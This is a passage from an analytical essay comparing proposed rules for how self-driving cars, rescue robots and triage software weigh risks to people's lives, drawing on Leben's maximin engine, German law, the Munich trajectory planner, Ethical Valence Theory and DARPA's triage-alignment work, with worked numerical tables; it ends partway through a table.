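A survival rule can also put people at risk because they took precautions. Leben discusses an article in which Jesse Kirkpatrick, a motorcyclist, complained that crash algorithms would penalise riders for wearing helmets. According to official US figures that Kirkpatrick cited, helmets reduce fatalities by 22–42%.

Suppose a car must hit one of two cyclists. The one with a helmet would have a 0.80 chance of surviving and the one without would have a 0.70 chance, so the helmet cuts the risk of death by a third. The car could always hit the same cyclist or choose between them by lottery.

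| What the car does | Chance of survival with helmet | Chance of survival without helmet | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hits the cyclist with the helmet | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Hits the cyclist with the helmet 60% of the time | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| Ignores the helmet and tosses a coin | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Always hits the cyclist without the helmet | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Minimising expected deaths selects the first row. Maximin does too, whether it compares final chances or losses, but if it may use lotteries, it selects the second row, where the two cyclists have equal chances. Ex ante contractualism selects the first row because the cyclist without a helmet has more to lose. A value-of-life scale that gives the two cyclists equal weights also selects the first row if it takes their risks into account. Gerdes and Thornton's ranking treats the two alike because it puts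 all cyclists in one category.

If neither cyclist wore a helmet, a coin toss would give each a 0.85 chance of surviving. Under the rule in the first row, putting on a helmet reduces the wearer's chance to 0.80 and raises the other cyclist's to 1.00. Leben dismisses the worry that this would put people off wearing helmets. As with seat belts, dilemmas are too rare to have that effect. He takes the charge of unfairness more seriously, but says that "punish" and "target" are the wrong words because the program doesn't aim to harm anyone. He adds that if people would choose leximin from the original position, the result is fair by definition.

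This reply doesn't answer the complaint. The cyclist with the helmet can accept that the car has no wish to hit her and still object that she is in more danger because she was careful. Calling the result fair by definition doesn't help either, because the result is a reason to doubt that leximin is fair. A stronger reply is that treating her fairly, by ignoring the helmet and tossing a coin, adds 0.05 expected deaths to each such emergency. A person who didn't know which cyclist they would be would have an average chance of survival of 0.90 under the rule in the first row and 0.875 under the coin toss.

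The helmet case is like the case of the 80-year-old and the 20-year-old. Youth, like a helmet, protects people in a crash, so a survival rule directs the risk towards the young. Many people will find this easier to accept than directing risk towards a cyclist with a helmet, perhaps because the cyclist chose to wear it, while nobody earns their youth. A designer who agreed could include age in the survival estimates and ignore safety equipment. Leben's distinction between physical and social facts can't explain that choice, because age and wearing a helmet are both physical facts.

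### Rules in Germany and the EU

Germany has gone further than advice on this question. Its transport minister first appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), whose members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car-company executives and a bishop. The commission's ninth rule strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features" in an unavoidable accident. Its examples of such features are age, gender and physical or mental constitution, and don't include helmet use.

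This clearly rules out a value-of-life scale that favours children. It also seems to rule out using age to predict survival, since an 80-year-old is more likely to die because of their physical constitution. The car would then have to treat the 80-year-old and the 20-year-old alike, and accept 0.45 expected deaths instead of 0.30. The Ethics Commission also says that programming a car to choose an injury over a death could be justified, which requires some prediction of how bad a crash will be. A car could predict this without distinguishing between people by estimating what an impact at a given speed and angle would do to an average person.

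The Ethics Commission bases the prohibition on human dignity. It follows a 2006 judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others because doing so treats them as mere instruments. The commission nevertheless thinks that software designed to reduce the number of victims could be acceptable if it lowers every road user's risk equally. Nobody knows beforehand who will be hurt, so everyone has reason to want the software, much as they would want a vaccine that harms a few unknown people. The commission's members couldn't agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger.

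Lowering everyone's risk equally may conflict with ignoring personal features. Suppose new software reduces a young pedestrian's yearly risk of death from 10 in a million to 6, and a frail pedestrian's from 10 to 9. To reduce both risks equally, the software might need to recognise frail people and give them more room. If the prohibition covers only unavoidable accidents, as its wording suggests, a car could still do this in ordinary driving.

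Whether people helped to create the danger does matter under the ninth rule. Those who take part in generating "mobility risks" must not sacrifice those who don't. But the Ethics Commission also denies that passengers have a duty to give up their lives for others. It's hard to apply these principles to the braking-or-swerving case. The passenger's journey creates the risk, which suggests that the car should protect the pedestrians. But the pedestrians are in the road, and a car that brakes in its lane isn't obviously sacrificing them. For Leben, whether someone is a passenger or a pedestrian matters only because it affects their chance of survival.

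The Ethics Commission ranks humans, animals and property in much the same order as Leben does. A car must accept harm to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. If no person is at risk, protecting highly developed animals takes priority over avoiding simple property damage, because animals can suffer. The Commission acknowledges that property damage can itself endanger people, for example if a tanker spills oil or a crash cuts off a city's electricity. It keeps the simple ranking because cars can't yet predict such effects and the ranking should prevent the most harm in most cases.

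The priority of life doesn't forbid all risky driving, either. It applies to dangers that remain after every precaution. For ordinary driving, the Ethics Commission asks only that automated systems cause less harm than human drivers. The Commission also says, "There is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom."

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report by an independent expert group, makes recommendations on road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility. According to AIhub's *Ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (2020), there are twenty recommendations, addressed to manufacturers and policymakers, among others. The group advised the European Commission, so its recommendations don't bind a manufacturer as a statute would.

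Germany does have a statute. Its road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), which the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz publishes, now has a section, 1e, on cars that drive without a human driver in approved areas. As amended up to May 2026, it requires such cars to have an accident-avoidance system that:

- aims to avoid and reduce harm;
- considers the importance of the different legal interests at stake when it can't avoid harming one of them, with human life as the highest priority;
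- gives no further weight to personal features when it can't avoid endangering one human life or another.

A car may also have type approval under a 2022 EU regulation, but on the act's wording, that approval replaces only the German operating permit. The car must still meet the requirements in section 1e, including the one on personal features.

The act prohibits weighting by personal features, whereas the earlier Ethics Commission report prohibits any distinction based on them. Section 1e doesn't list the features or specify whether predicting survival counts as weighting. A manufacturer could therefore argue that a car may use age to estimate the pedestrians' chances of 0.40 and 0.70, as long as it counts each death equally. Somebody relying on the Commission's report could answer that the car still hits the 20-year-old because of her age. The wording of section 1e fits the manufacturer's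 reading slightly better but doesn't clearly exclude the other.

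## How do proposed designs combine risks to several people?

German law requires self-driving cars to give human life the highest priority and forbids weighting lives by personal characteristics, but it doesn't specify how to weigh a small risk to one person against a larger risk to another. Engineers have to supply a formula for that, and several have published one.

### Multiplying probability by consequence

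The simplest formula multiplies the size of each bad event by its probability and adds up the results. It comes from risk management, which engineers already use for reactors and floods. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) proposes that cars use it for every driving decision, not just emergencies. Google's patent about the hidden traffic light uses the same calculation.

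To compare deaths with delays, Goodall points to the official US values, which were then $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of one person's travel time. At those values, one expected death is as bad as about 707,000 hours of delay.

The car also has to work from uncertain readings. In one of Goodall's examples, it estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road if she is there, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. He doesn't give the consequences, so suppose the car couldn't stop in time, hitting her would have a 10% chance of killing her, and hitting a vehicle in the blind spot would have a 1% chance of killing someone. Staying in the lane then carries 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.063 expected deaths, and changing lanes carries 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. Even if both assumed chances of death were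 wrong by a factor of ten, the car should still change lanes.

Investigators can retrace this calculation after a crash, and engineers can adjust the numbers. The recommended action also always takes probability into account. Goodall contrasts this method with Gerdes and Thornton's ranking, which requires a car to avoid other vehicles whenever it can. A car that followed the ranking strictly might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle, even when braking would lead to a much milder crash.

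The main weakness is that the method ignores who bears the risk. Goodall describes another Google patent, in which a car has a truck on its left and a small car on its right. Moving towards the small car reduces the total risk because a crash with the truck would be worse. But over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, without either group having been consulted.

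Goodall also thinks the value of a statistical life is too low when somebody is likely to die, and suggests that the penalty should rise exponentially with the probability of death. He gives no formula, but one version gives each person a penalty of e^(kp) − 1, where p is their probability of death and k controls how steeply the penalty rises. With k = 7, a 0.60 risk counts about 157 times as much as a 0.05 risk. In the braking-or-swerving case, the total penalty is then 64.4 for braking and 66.5 for swerving, so the car brakes, as it would under maximin. With a hundred pedestrians, the total is about 3,200 for braking and 108 for swerving, so the car swerves, whereas under maximin it would still brake.

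This seems a good compromise for a single emergency, but it handles repeated risks poorly. Ten successive 0.05 risks to the same person combine to give a 0.40 chance of death, which scores 15.6 if the car treats it as one risk. If the car scores each step separately, the total is only 4.2.

### How the Munich planner estimates risk

A trajectory planner from the Technical University of Munich is designed to include fairness in the formula itself. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes the design and a first test. Geisslinger's 2024 thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, which Leben helped to examine, adds a survey to set the weights.

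The planner works in four steps:

1. Generate many possible paths for the next two seconds, and estimate the risk to each road user on each path.
2. Sort the paths into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above the maximum acceptable risk, and valid.
3. Calculate a cost for each path in the best level available.
4. Follow the cheapest path for one time step, then plan again.

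A neural network predicts where other road users will go. For each moment, it gives each one's most likely position and a bell-shaped spread of probability around it. The probability of a collision is the share of that spread within the space the car will occupy.

To estimate harm, the planner calculates how much a collision would change a person's velocity. If the two parties have masses m₁ and m₂ and speeds v₁ and v₂, and collide at an angle α, the change for the first is:

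Δv = m₂ ÷ (m₁ + m₂) × √(v₁² + v₂² − 2v₁v₂ cos α)

Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still. The pedestrian's velocity changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. The planner then converts this change into harm between 0 and 1:

H = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The constants come from US crash records. They differ between people inside and outside vehicles, and c_area depends on where the impact hits a vehicle. H is the probability that the collision causes at least one serious injury. The planner ignores age and gender, in line with the German rules.

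A person's risk at any moment is the collision probability multiplied by H, and the planner uses the highest value along the path. Adding the values from every moment would count much of the same danger repeatedly, since a pedestrian in the way now will probably still be in the way a tenth of a second later.

Leben's crash algorithm counts only survival, so it gives no weight to paralysis. The Munich planner has the opposite fault, because its scale counts a serious injury the same whether or not the victim dies. Geisslinger and colleagues chose this because they didn't want to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But a planner that scores a broken thigh the same as a death will sometimes risk a death to avoid a slightly higher chance of a broken thigh, which most people would consider a mistake.

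### Four terms in one cost

The risk cost of a path has four parts:

| Part | What it measures | Weight in the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | The average of everyone's risks | 0.53 |
| Equality | The average gap between two people's risks | 0.12 |
| Worst-off person | The greatest harm anyone would suffer in a collision, however unlikely, raised to a power γ | 0.35 |
| Responsibility | The average of each person's risk multiplied by their responsibility for it | 0.53, subtracted |

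The power γ is at least 1 and compensates for harms usually being much larger numbers than risks. Responsibility runs from 0 to just below 1. If a cyclist ran a red light and the designer set the cyclist's responsibility at 0.3, the cyclist's risk would count 70% as much in the total.

Geisslinger and colleagues and Leben both draw on Rawls, but their rules for protecting the worst-off person differ. Leben's maximin compares people's chances of survival, which depend partly on how likely a collision is. Geisslinger and colleagues' term leaves out that likelihood, so a terrible crash with a one-in-a-million chance of happening counts as much as one that is certain.

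In ordinary driving, the planner adds this risk cost to costs for comfort and progress. If every path exceeds the maximum acceptable risk, it chooses a path based on risk alone. Safety therefore takes lexical priority only in an emergency. If it always did, the car could never drive. The threshold can also stop the car from overtaking a cyclist when it could wait behind.

Geisslinger and colleagues don't give a value for the threshold. Any value would apply to only two seconds of driving at a time, so it would be a weak limit on the risk of a whole journey. An hour contains 1,800 two-second periods, so a car that stayed exactly at a limit of one in a million would have about a one-in-560 chance of seriously injuring somebody each hour.

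### Choosing the weights by survey

To find the weights, Geisslinger asked people nine questions about two strangers in danger. One question offered these options:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Average risk | Gap in risk | Greatest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 80% chance of harm 0.6 | Safe | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Option B | 70% chance of harm 0.4 | 20% chance of harm 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 1.0 |

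The average risk is the same, so someone who chooses A must put more weight on the worst-off person than on equality. Each participant's nine answers together narrow down their three weights.

Geisslinger excluded 26 of the 273 participants for answering at least one question in under two seconds, and the thesis uses the average weights of the other 247. The model describes individual people quite well, since some set of weights fitted all nine answers for 80.6% of participants, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random.

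The averages may not describe a consensus. The weight participants gave the worst-off person ranged over about 85 percentage points, and averaging hides this disagreement, as it does in the voting proposals. About 80% of participants were men, most were German, and the largest age group was 20 to 30. Participants also judged the cases as outsiders, whereas Rawls's chooser might turn out to be either person and could reasonably be more cautious.

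Geisslinger gives an example in which two people can either both have a certain collision, with harms of 0.6 and 0.5, or each have a 50% chance of a collision with harm 1.0. The worst-off term alone selects the first option. He expects many people to prefer the second, and uses the case to argue against relying on that term alone. But the average survey weights also lead to the first option, which has a cost of 0.51 against 0.62 for the second when γ is 1.

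### Testing the planner on 2,000 scenarios

Both works tested the planner on 2,000 simulated scenarios, some from recorded traffic and others designed to be dangerous. The earlier work gave the principles equal weights, and the thesis used the weights from the survey. Both compared the planner with a "selfish" version that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk.

In the thesis, the standard planner caused the most harm to every type of road user. The survey-weighted planner caused 0.51 more harm to the car's own occupants than the selfish planner did, and 0.84 less to everyone else. Harm is measured in probabilities of serious injury, so each difference amounts to less than one serious injury over all 2,000 scenarios.

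Total harm was 14.90 for a planner based only on total risk, 15.21 for the survey-weighted planner, and 15.54 for the selfish one. Harm to pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users was lowest for a planner based only on equality, at 0.89, compared with 1.50 for the survey-weighted planner and 1.58 for the total-risk planner. The fairness terms therefore slightly reduced harm to vulnerable road users but slightly increased total harm.

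These differences are too small to support much confidence, because a few crashes could change the order. In the earlier test, the fair and selfish planners did about equally well for vulnerable people when Geisslinger and colleagues counted actual collisions instead of estimated risks. They attributed the mismatch between the two measures partly to the small number of accidents.

The clearest result is that using the worst-off term alone led to higher maximum risks for every group than using total risk or equality alone. For some people outside the car, the risk exceeded 0.3. This presumably happened because the term, though meant to protect the worst-off person, ignores how likely a collision is. Leben's version includes that likelihood, so the result doesn't count against it.

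The other vehicles followed fixed routes and never reacted to the car, so they sometimes drove into the back of it when a real driver would have braked. For this reason, neither test included the responsibility term.

### The planner in the braking-or-swerving case

We can apply a simplified version of the planner to the risks of death from the braking-or-swerving case. If we assume the collisions are certain, each person's risk equals their harm. We can also set γ to 1 and start by assuming that nobody is responsible.

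| | Brake | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.340 | 0.233 |
| Average gap | 0.320 | 0.367 |
| Greatest harm | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| Cost with survey weights | 0.394 | 0.378 |
| Cost with equal weights | 0.387 | 0.400 |

The car swerves with the survey weights but brakes with the equal weights from the earlier test. If the other two weights keep their survey ratio, it brakes whenever total risk carries less than about 45% of the weight. With a hundred pedestrians in the road, it swerves under both sets of weights.

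Uncertainty about whether a collision will happen can matter as much as the weights. Suppose a pedestrian's 0.50 risk under braking came from a 50% chance of a collision that would certainly be fatal. The greatest harm under braking would then be 1.00, and the car would swerve with either set of weights. Leben's maximin would still make it brake, because the pedestrian's chance of survival hasn't changed.

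Responsibility has a large effect too. If the pedestrians stepped out illegally and the designer sets their responsibility above about 0.10, the survey-weighted car brakes and endangers them. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the choice of these values to future research. They acknowledge that a careless pedestrian differs from one running for their life, and a car could hardly tell the two apart.

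People in no danger can also change the choice. Suppose four bystanders stand safely on the pavement. Including them lowers the average risk of both actions and shrinks the difference between the two averages, but doesn't change the greatest harm. With the survey weights, braking now has the lower score, 0.281 against 0.285 for swerving, so the car brakes instead of swerving. The designers divided by the number of road users to keep scores on the same scale across situations. But it is hard to see why the pedestrians should face more danger because four other people are safe.

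The equality term causes a more serious problem, because the planner can reduce inequality by endangering whoever is safest. Suppose one path gives two cyclists risks of 0.10 and 0.02, and another gives them 0.10 and 0.08. The greatest harm is the same on both paths. The second path is worse for the second cyclist and no better for the first, but with equal weights the planner ranks it higher. Its weighted total is 0.01 lower, because the average risk rises by 0.03 while the gap falls by 0.06.

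The survey weights avoid this mistake when the safer cyclist has little responsibility, but if that responsibility is above about 0.55, the planner again chooses the worse path. Geisslinger and colleagues designed the responsibility term so that the car would never raise a responsible person's risk without any benefit, but the equality term can undo this protection. A designer could fix this by first removing any path that is worse for somebody and better for nobody, then calculating the costs of the remaining paths.

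### Ranking people and protecting passengers

Ethical Valence Theory uses claims and ranks instead of a weighted sum. In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) hold that every road user has a claim on the car not to be harmed, and that the claim is stronger when the injury would be worse. Each person also has a "valence", a rank that reflects how much the public would want the car to protect them. In their example, young pedestrians rank highest, followed by old pedestrians and then young passengers.

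The theory applies only when every action would harm someone or break a traffic rule. A "moral profile" then combines the claims and ranks. They describe two:

- Risk-averse altruism protects the highest-ranked person unless this would put the car's passengers at severe risk.
- Threshold egoism protects the passengers unless this would put a higher-ranked person at severe risk.

Evans and colleagues define harm as the change in a person's velocity multiplied by a constant for their vulnerability. They count a head-on crash between vehicles, or into a wall, as severe if the velocity changes by more than 28 km/h. For pedestrians the threshold is 25 km/h. They imagine a car that must hit an oncoming car, a young pedestrian or a wall. The table gives the expected harm, allowing for a 20% chance that the car misses its intended path.

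| What the car aims to hit | Passengers, at 54 km/h | Pedestrian, at 54 km/h | Passengers, at 27 km/h | Pedestrian, at 27 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car | 7.02 | 1.57 | 4.08 | 0.56 |
| Pedestrian | 2.46 | 12.57 | 1.12 | 4.51 |
| Wall | 12.64 | 1.57 | 4.86 | 0.56 |

At 27 km/h, the altruistic car hits the wall and the egoistic car hits the pedestrian, as their names suggest. At 54 km/h, every crash is severe, so the two cars swap choices. The altruistic profile goes back to protecting the passengers, and the car hits the pedestrian. The egoistic profile goes back to protecting higher-ranked people, and the car hits the wall.

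The same reversal happens in the braking-or-swerving case if the pedestrians outrank the passenger and a risk of death above 10% counts as severe. The altruistic car brakes because swerving would put the passenger at severe risk, and the egoistic car swerves because braking would put the pedestrians at severe risk. A buyer who chose a profile by its name could easily get the opposite of what they wanted.

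The change is also abrupt. An altruistic car would hit the wall at just under 28 km/h but the pedestrian at just over 28 km/h, though the danger to its passengers is almost the same at both speeds. And because the altruistic profile considers the highest-ranked person first, it could greatly increase an adult pedestrian's risk to slightly reduce a child's. The adult's rank gives them no protection unless the options are equally risky for the child, and even then the car's own harm breaks the tie.

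Evans and colleagues want to prevent the car from adding up different people's claims, but numbers still affect their ranking, because a group with more high-ranked members outranks a group with fewer. They also accept that their example conflicts with the German ban on distinguishing people by age. A designer could avoid this conflict by ranking only types of road user, such as pedestrians and vehicle occupants.

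They defend some partiality towards passengers because people expect it and may not use cars that lack it. Brian Berkey disagrees in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2022), which concerns roads shared by automated and human-driven cars. He argues that companies must not systematically put their own passengers ahead of people in other vehicles, because risk should be distributed fairly.

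Berkey's view seems right for ordinary traffic. People in automated cars already get most of the benefit if those cars are safer, and people who can't afford one shouldn't face extra danger. But fairness increases the buyer's risk. In the Munich simulations, the average risk to the car itself was 3.42 in 100,000 with the survey-weighted planner, about 50% higher than the 2.29 in 100,000 with the selfish one.

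### Refusing to decide by numbers alone

Tobey Scharding's *Recognize Everyone's Interests* (2021) considers emergencies in which somebody is bound to die. She argues that killing a smaller group just because it is smaller disrespects the people in it. The algorithm she defends would probably kill fewer people, but not because of numbers alone.

A lottery weighted by the size of each group would fit that description. If a car must kill either one passenger or two pedestrians, it would spare the pedestrians two thirds of the time and the passenger one third. Everyone's interests would then affect the result. On average, 1.33 people would die, compared with 1.00 if the car always spared the larger group.

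The passenger might reasonably value that one-third chance. But as with David and the five others who needed the same drug, people who didn't yet know their positions would all be safer under a rule that saves the larger group. Here, each would have a 0.67 chance of survival, compared with 0.56 under the lottery. Someone who prefers the lottery must think respect for the smaller group is worth this loss, and also needs another way to handle risks short of certain death.

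### Asking whether a decision would look wrong afterwards

The designs so far require the designer to choose one way to judge outcomes. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) use several moral theories to judge the same decision. They adapt the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's method of hypothetical retrospection, which means imagining each way a decision could turn out and asking whether the decision would then look like a mistake.

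A decision can turn out badly without being a mistake. Suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If it researches the drug and fails, it can still defend its choice because the risk was reasonable. If it makes the beauty product instead, it misses a chance to save lives.

The software applies this idea by comparing complete plans. There is an objection to an outcome under a theory if another plan could have led to something better and also looked better beforehand. To calculate a plan's "non-acceptability", the software multiplies the probability of each outcome by the number of objections to it, then adds the results. It chooses the plan with the lowest score.

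Kolker and colleagues use a standard case in which Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In their simplest version, Hal must survive two hours. He has a 0.16 chance of surviving if he waits, and he and Carla each have a 0.75 chance if he steals. Suppose one theory covers only Hal's life and another only Carla's, and each allows one objection to an outcome. Waiting raises an objection under Hal's theory whenever he dies, which happens 84% of the time. Stealing raises one under Carla's theory whenever she dies, which happens 25% of the time. Stealing therefore has the lower score.

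In the full test, Hal faced a 200-minute wait for a delivery and could change his mind every ten minutes. When the two theories had equal rank, the software chose to steal, with a score of 0.109. When Carla's theory ranked first, it chose to wait, because no benefit to Hal could then justify any risk to her. This lexical priority between people is even harsher than lexical priority between survival and other goods.

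Adding a rule against theft raised the score for stealing to 0.237, but the software still chose to steal. Kolker and colleagues report that the score fell to 0.147 when the rule allowed theft with compensation. But Carla's theory also has a lower rank in that test, according to their results table, so compensation may not explain the fall.

To apply the method to the braking-or-swerving case, we can use one theory for the passenger's life and another for the pedestrians' lives. Under the passenger's theory, swerving is objectionable if the passenger dies, which has a probability of 0.60. Under the pedestrians' theory, braking is objectionable if at least one pedestrian dies. That probability is 0.50 if the pedestrians' fates are linked, so the car brakes, but 0.75 if their fates are independent, so the car swerves.

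If a hundred pedestrians would all live or all die together, the probability is still 0.50, so the car would brake and risk all hundred lives. The designer could avoid this by using a single theory that counts every death equally. But a plan with the best expected result under the only theory can't face objections, so the method would just minimise expected deaths. Retrospection makes a difference only when theories disagree, and somebody still has to choose the theories and rank them.

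Kolker and colleagues also let the designer set a budget for resources such as time. The software discards any plan expected to exceed the budget, then compares the rest ethically. A survival rule would consider lives first, whereas this software rejects a life-saving plan if it is expected to go even slightly over budget. They intend the budget to stop an agent from doing good deeds forever without reaching its goal, but a rescue robot would need a much larger one than a delivery van.

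Speed is another obstacle. The insulin problem had only 286 combinations of situation and time, and took a laptop between 52 and 77 milliseconds. Kolker and colleagues expect the computation to grow exponentially with larger problems, and recommend the method for small ones that need careful ethical scrutiny. It would probably be too slow for a car in traffic, though a hospital might have time to use it.

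### Later planners and the industry's patents

*Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) modifies the model from the Munich design and tries to improve the network that predicts how other road users will move. Better predictions would help with any of these formulas, but they wouldn't determine what weights to use. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes judging a car's path by how well it fits human reasons, and draws on philosophical work about keeping automated systems under meaningful human control.

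Google's two patents describe how a car could weigh risks, but a patent doesn't commit a company to using its method. Goodall notes that Google may never have used the method in the patent about the hidden traffic light. The Munich group has released its planner's code, so anyone can change a weight and see which path the car takes. To check a manufacturer's rule in the same way, outsiders would need its weights, its threshold for acceptable risk and its estimates of harm.

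## How do rescue machines, triage systems and language models weigh lives?

Unlike a car in an emergency, which spreads danger among people who were safe a moment earlier, a rescue robot arrives when people are already in danger, and it often can't reach all of them in time. Maximin works differently for the robot because the person with the lowest chance of survival is nearly always someone it leaves behind.

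Leben takes an example from the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot saves a man from a river instead of a girl because he is more likely to survive. Suppose the man would have a 0.45 chance of survival if rescued and the girl a 0.11 chance. If neither could survive without help, leximin favours the man. But if the man would have a 0.02 chance without help and the girl a 0.01 chance, leximin favours the girl. Saving the man leaves a lowest chance of 0.01, while saving the girl leaves a lowest chance of 0.02. The robot therefore has to save the girl because her chance without help is one percentage point lower, even though the man's chance with help is 34 points higher.

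### Leben's rules for rescue

Leben's ethics engine compares how much each person's chance of survival falls, not their final chances. He works through four situations, measuring losses in percentage points. Anyone the robot helps first loses nothing.

| Who needs help | Loss to each person who has to wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Two people in similar health | 99 | Either, at random |
| One person and a group of two, all in similar health | 99 | The group of two |
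| One sick person, and two healthy people who could hold out for a while | Sick 80, healthy 50 | The sick person |
| One sick person, and two healthy people who would almost certainly die | Sick 30, healthy 99 | The healthy people |

A lifeguard who leaves a good swimmer treading water to reach someone who can't swim follows the same reasoning as the robot that helps the sick person first. But in the table, this choice leads to 0.20 more expected deaths, because the two healthy people lose 100 points between them, while the sick person would have lost 80.

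In the last row, the sick person loses only 30 points because she already had little chance of surviving. The robot would make the same choice with one healthy person and a hundred sick people, accepting 30 expected deaths to prevent one. Leben accepts that the choice would stay the same however many sick people there were, which is hard to reconcile with a theory meant to protect the worst-off.

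Leben thinks staff at Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans made a similar switch after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when floodwater surrounded the hospital and the power failed. Staff first gave the sickest patients priority for evacuation, then reversed the order when they came to believe that healthy people might die too. Under Leben's rule, a small difference in estimated risk can decide who goes first. If sick patients start with a 0.30 chance of survival and healthy people with 0.99, the sick go first as long as a healthy person who waits keeps a chance above 0.69. At 0.68, the healthy go first. Leben admits the staff may have misjudged how bad things were. The hospital's medical chairperson also put patients with do-not-resuscitate orders last, reasoning that they had the least to lose. But such an order rules out one treatment and doesn't show that the patient is close to death.

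In Leben's design, a patient's refusal overrides leximin when there is time to ask. He discusses Mary Northern, a 72-year-old with gangrene in both feet who refused amputation and seemed to be in denial about her disease. Her doctors and two judges had to decide whether she was competent. Leben's robot would respect her refusal as long as she was conscious and able to respond, a much lower standard than he sets for a customer who wants a facial tattoo. His main reason is that machines would be bad at judging competence, but that also applies to the tattoo customer, though perhaps refusing treatment should be easier than requesting harm.

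### Treating one patient or two

Suppose that after an earthquake a medical robot has time to treat either one patient with severe crush injuries or two patients who are bleeding heavily.

| Action | Crushed patient | Bleeding patient 1 | Bleeding patient 2 | Expected survivors | Lowest chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the crushed patient | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Treat the bleeding patients | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.82 | 0.02 |

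If the robot applies maximin to the patients' final chances of survival, it treats the crushed patient. In a hundred such emergencies, about 70 people would survive under this rule, compared with 182 if the robot always treated the other two.

Comparing losses doesn't reliably help. If all three were healthy before the earthquake, the largest loss is 0.90 when the robot treats the crushed patient and 0.98 when it doesn't, so it still treats her. If illness had already reduced her chance of surviving the month to 0.30, her loss can't exceed 0.28, so the robot treats the bleeding patients. It then saves more people, but only because she was ill before the earthquake.

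Leben says the engine should measure changes from people's current state, which in a rescue could mean their chances if nobody helps. His tables don't use that baseline, since a person who escapes a burning building scores 0 instead of a large gain. If they did, treating the crushed patient would produce gains of 0.08, 0 and 0, and treating the two bleeding patients would produce gains of 0, 0.60 and 0.60. Leximin would then choose the bleeding patients, because only one person would gain nothing, compared with two if the crushed patient were treated.

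That no longer looks like an improvement when the benefits are very unequal. Suppose the robot can either hand out water, which raises ten people's chances by 0.001 each, or dig out one person, which raises hers by 0.90. Somebody gains nothing either way, so under leximin the robot compares the next-lowest gains, 0.001 and zero, and hands out water. Leben adopted maximin partly to stop many small benefits from outweighing one person's grave loss, but with this baseline they would outweigh it.

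### What triage categories do

Triage after a disaster considers how much difference treatment would make. Rescue services commonly sort patients into four groups:

- immediate, for people who need prompt treatment to survive and are likely to benefit from it;
- delayed, for serious injuries that can wait;
- minimal, for minor injuries;
- expectant, for people who are unlikely to survive even with the treatment that staff can spare.

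Medics would probably class the crushed patient as expectant and the two bleeding patients as immediate, so they would treat the bleeding patients. They would give the crushed patient pain relief if they could, and reassess her if more help arrived. An ordinary emergency department has less need of the expectant category because it expects to treat everyone eventually. It generally sees the most urgent cases first, not the first to arrive, as Leben suggests.

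Triage doesn't simply minimise expected deaths. The groups are coarse, and somebody has to decide how low a chance of survival makes a patient expectant. Sorting also doesn't determine whether to spend an hour on one immediate patient or twenty minutes on each of three. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that health professionals often disagree about such choices because they weigh urgency, overall benefit and cost to society differently.

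### Software that follows a medic's priorities

DARPA, the US military's research agency, wants software that can handle this disagreement. It planned In the Moment as a three-and-a-half-year programme that would measure people's priorities and score how closely an algorithm matches them, so that the score predicts whether users will trust the algorithm (DARPA, 2022). *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes the aim as battlefield triage software aligned with trusted humans. The programme focuses on decisions where experts often disagree, rather than tasks with a clear right answer (DARPA, 2025).

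*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on 62 triage scenarios, with a medic's priorities represented as high or low levels of six attributes. Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and labelled the possible answers by these attributes.

| Attribute | What a high level means | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Sticking to the rules even when an exception would save time or effort | 3 |
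| Fairness | Treating people alike whatever their group, identity or past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Preferring a narrower range of outcomes, even at some cost on average | 8 |
| Continuing care | Staying with current patients instead of switching to new ones | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favouring patients with more moral merit | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | Saving the most people, even if this means withholding care that is unlikely to work | 21 |

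High utilitarianism resembles the reasoning behind the expectant category. None of the six attributes puts the worst-off patient first, so a medic who believed in maximin couldn't convey that priority to the software.

Hu and colleagues put the definition of an attribute in the model's instructions and asked it to decide as someone high or low on that attribute would. Alignment accuracy is the share of answers that match the label. The table gives the average accuracy across the six attributes, first for high targets and then for low ones.

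| Model | No definition | Definition | Definition and weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
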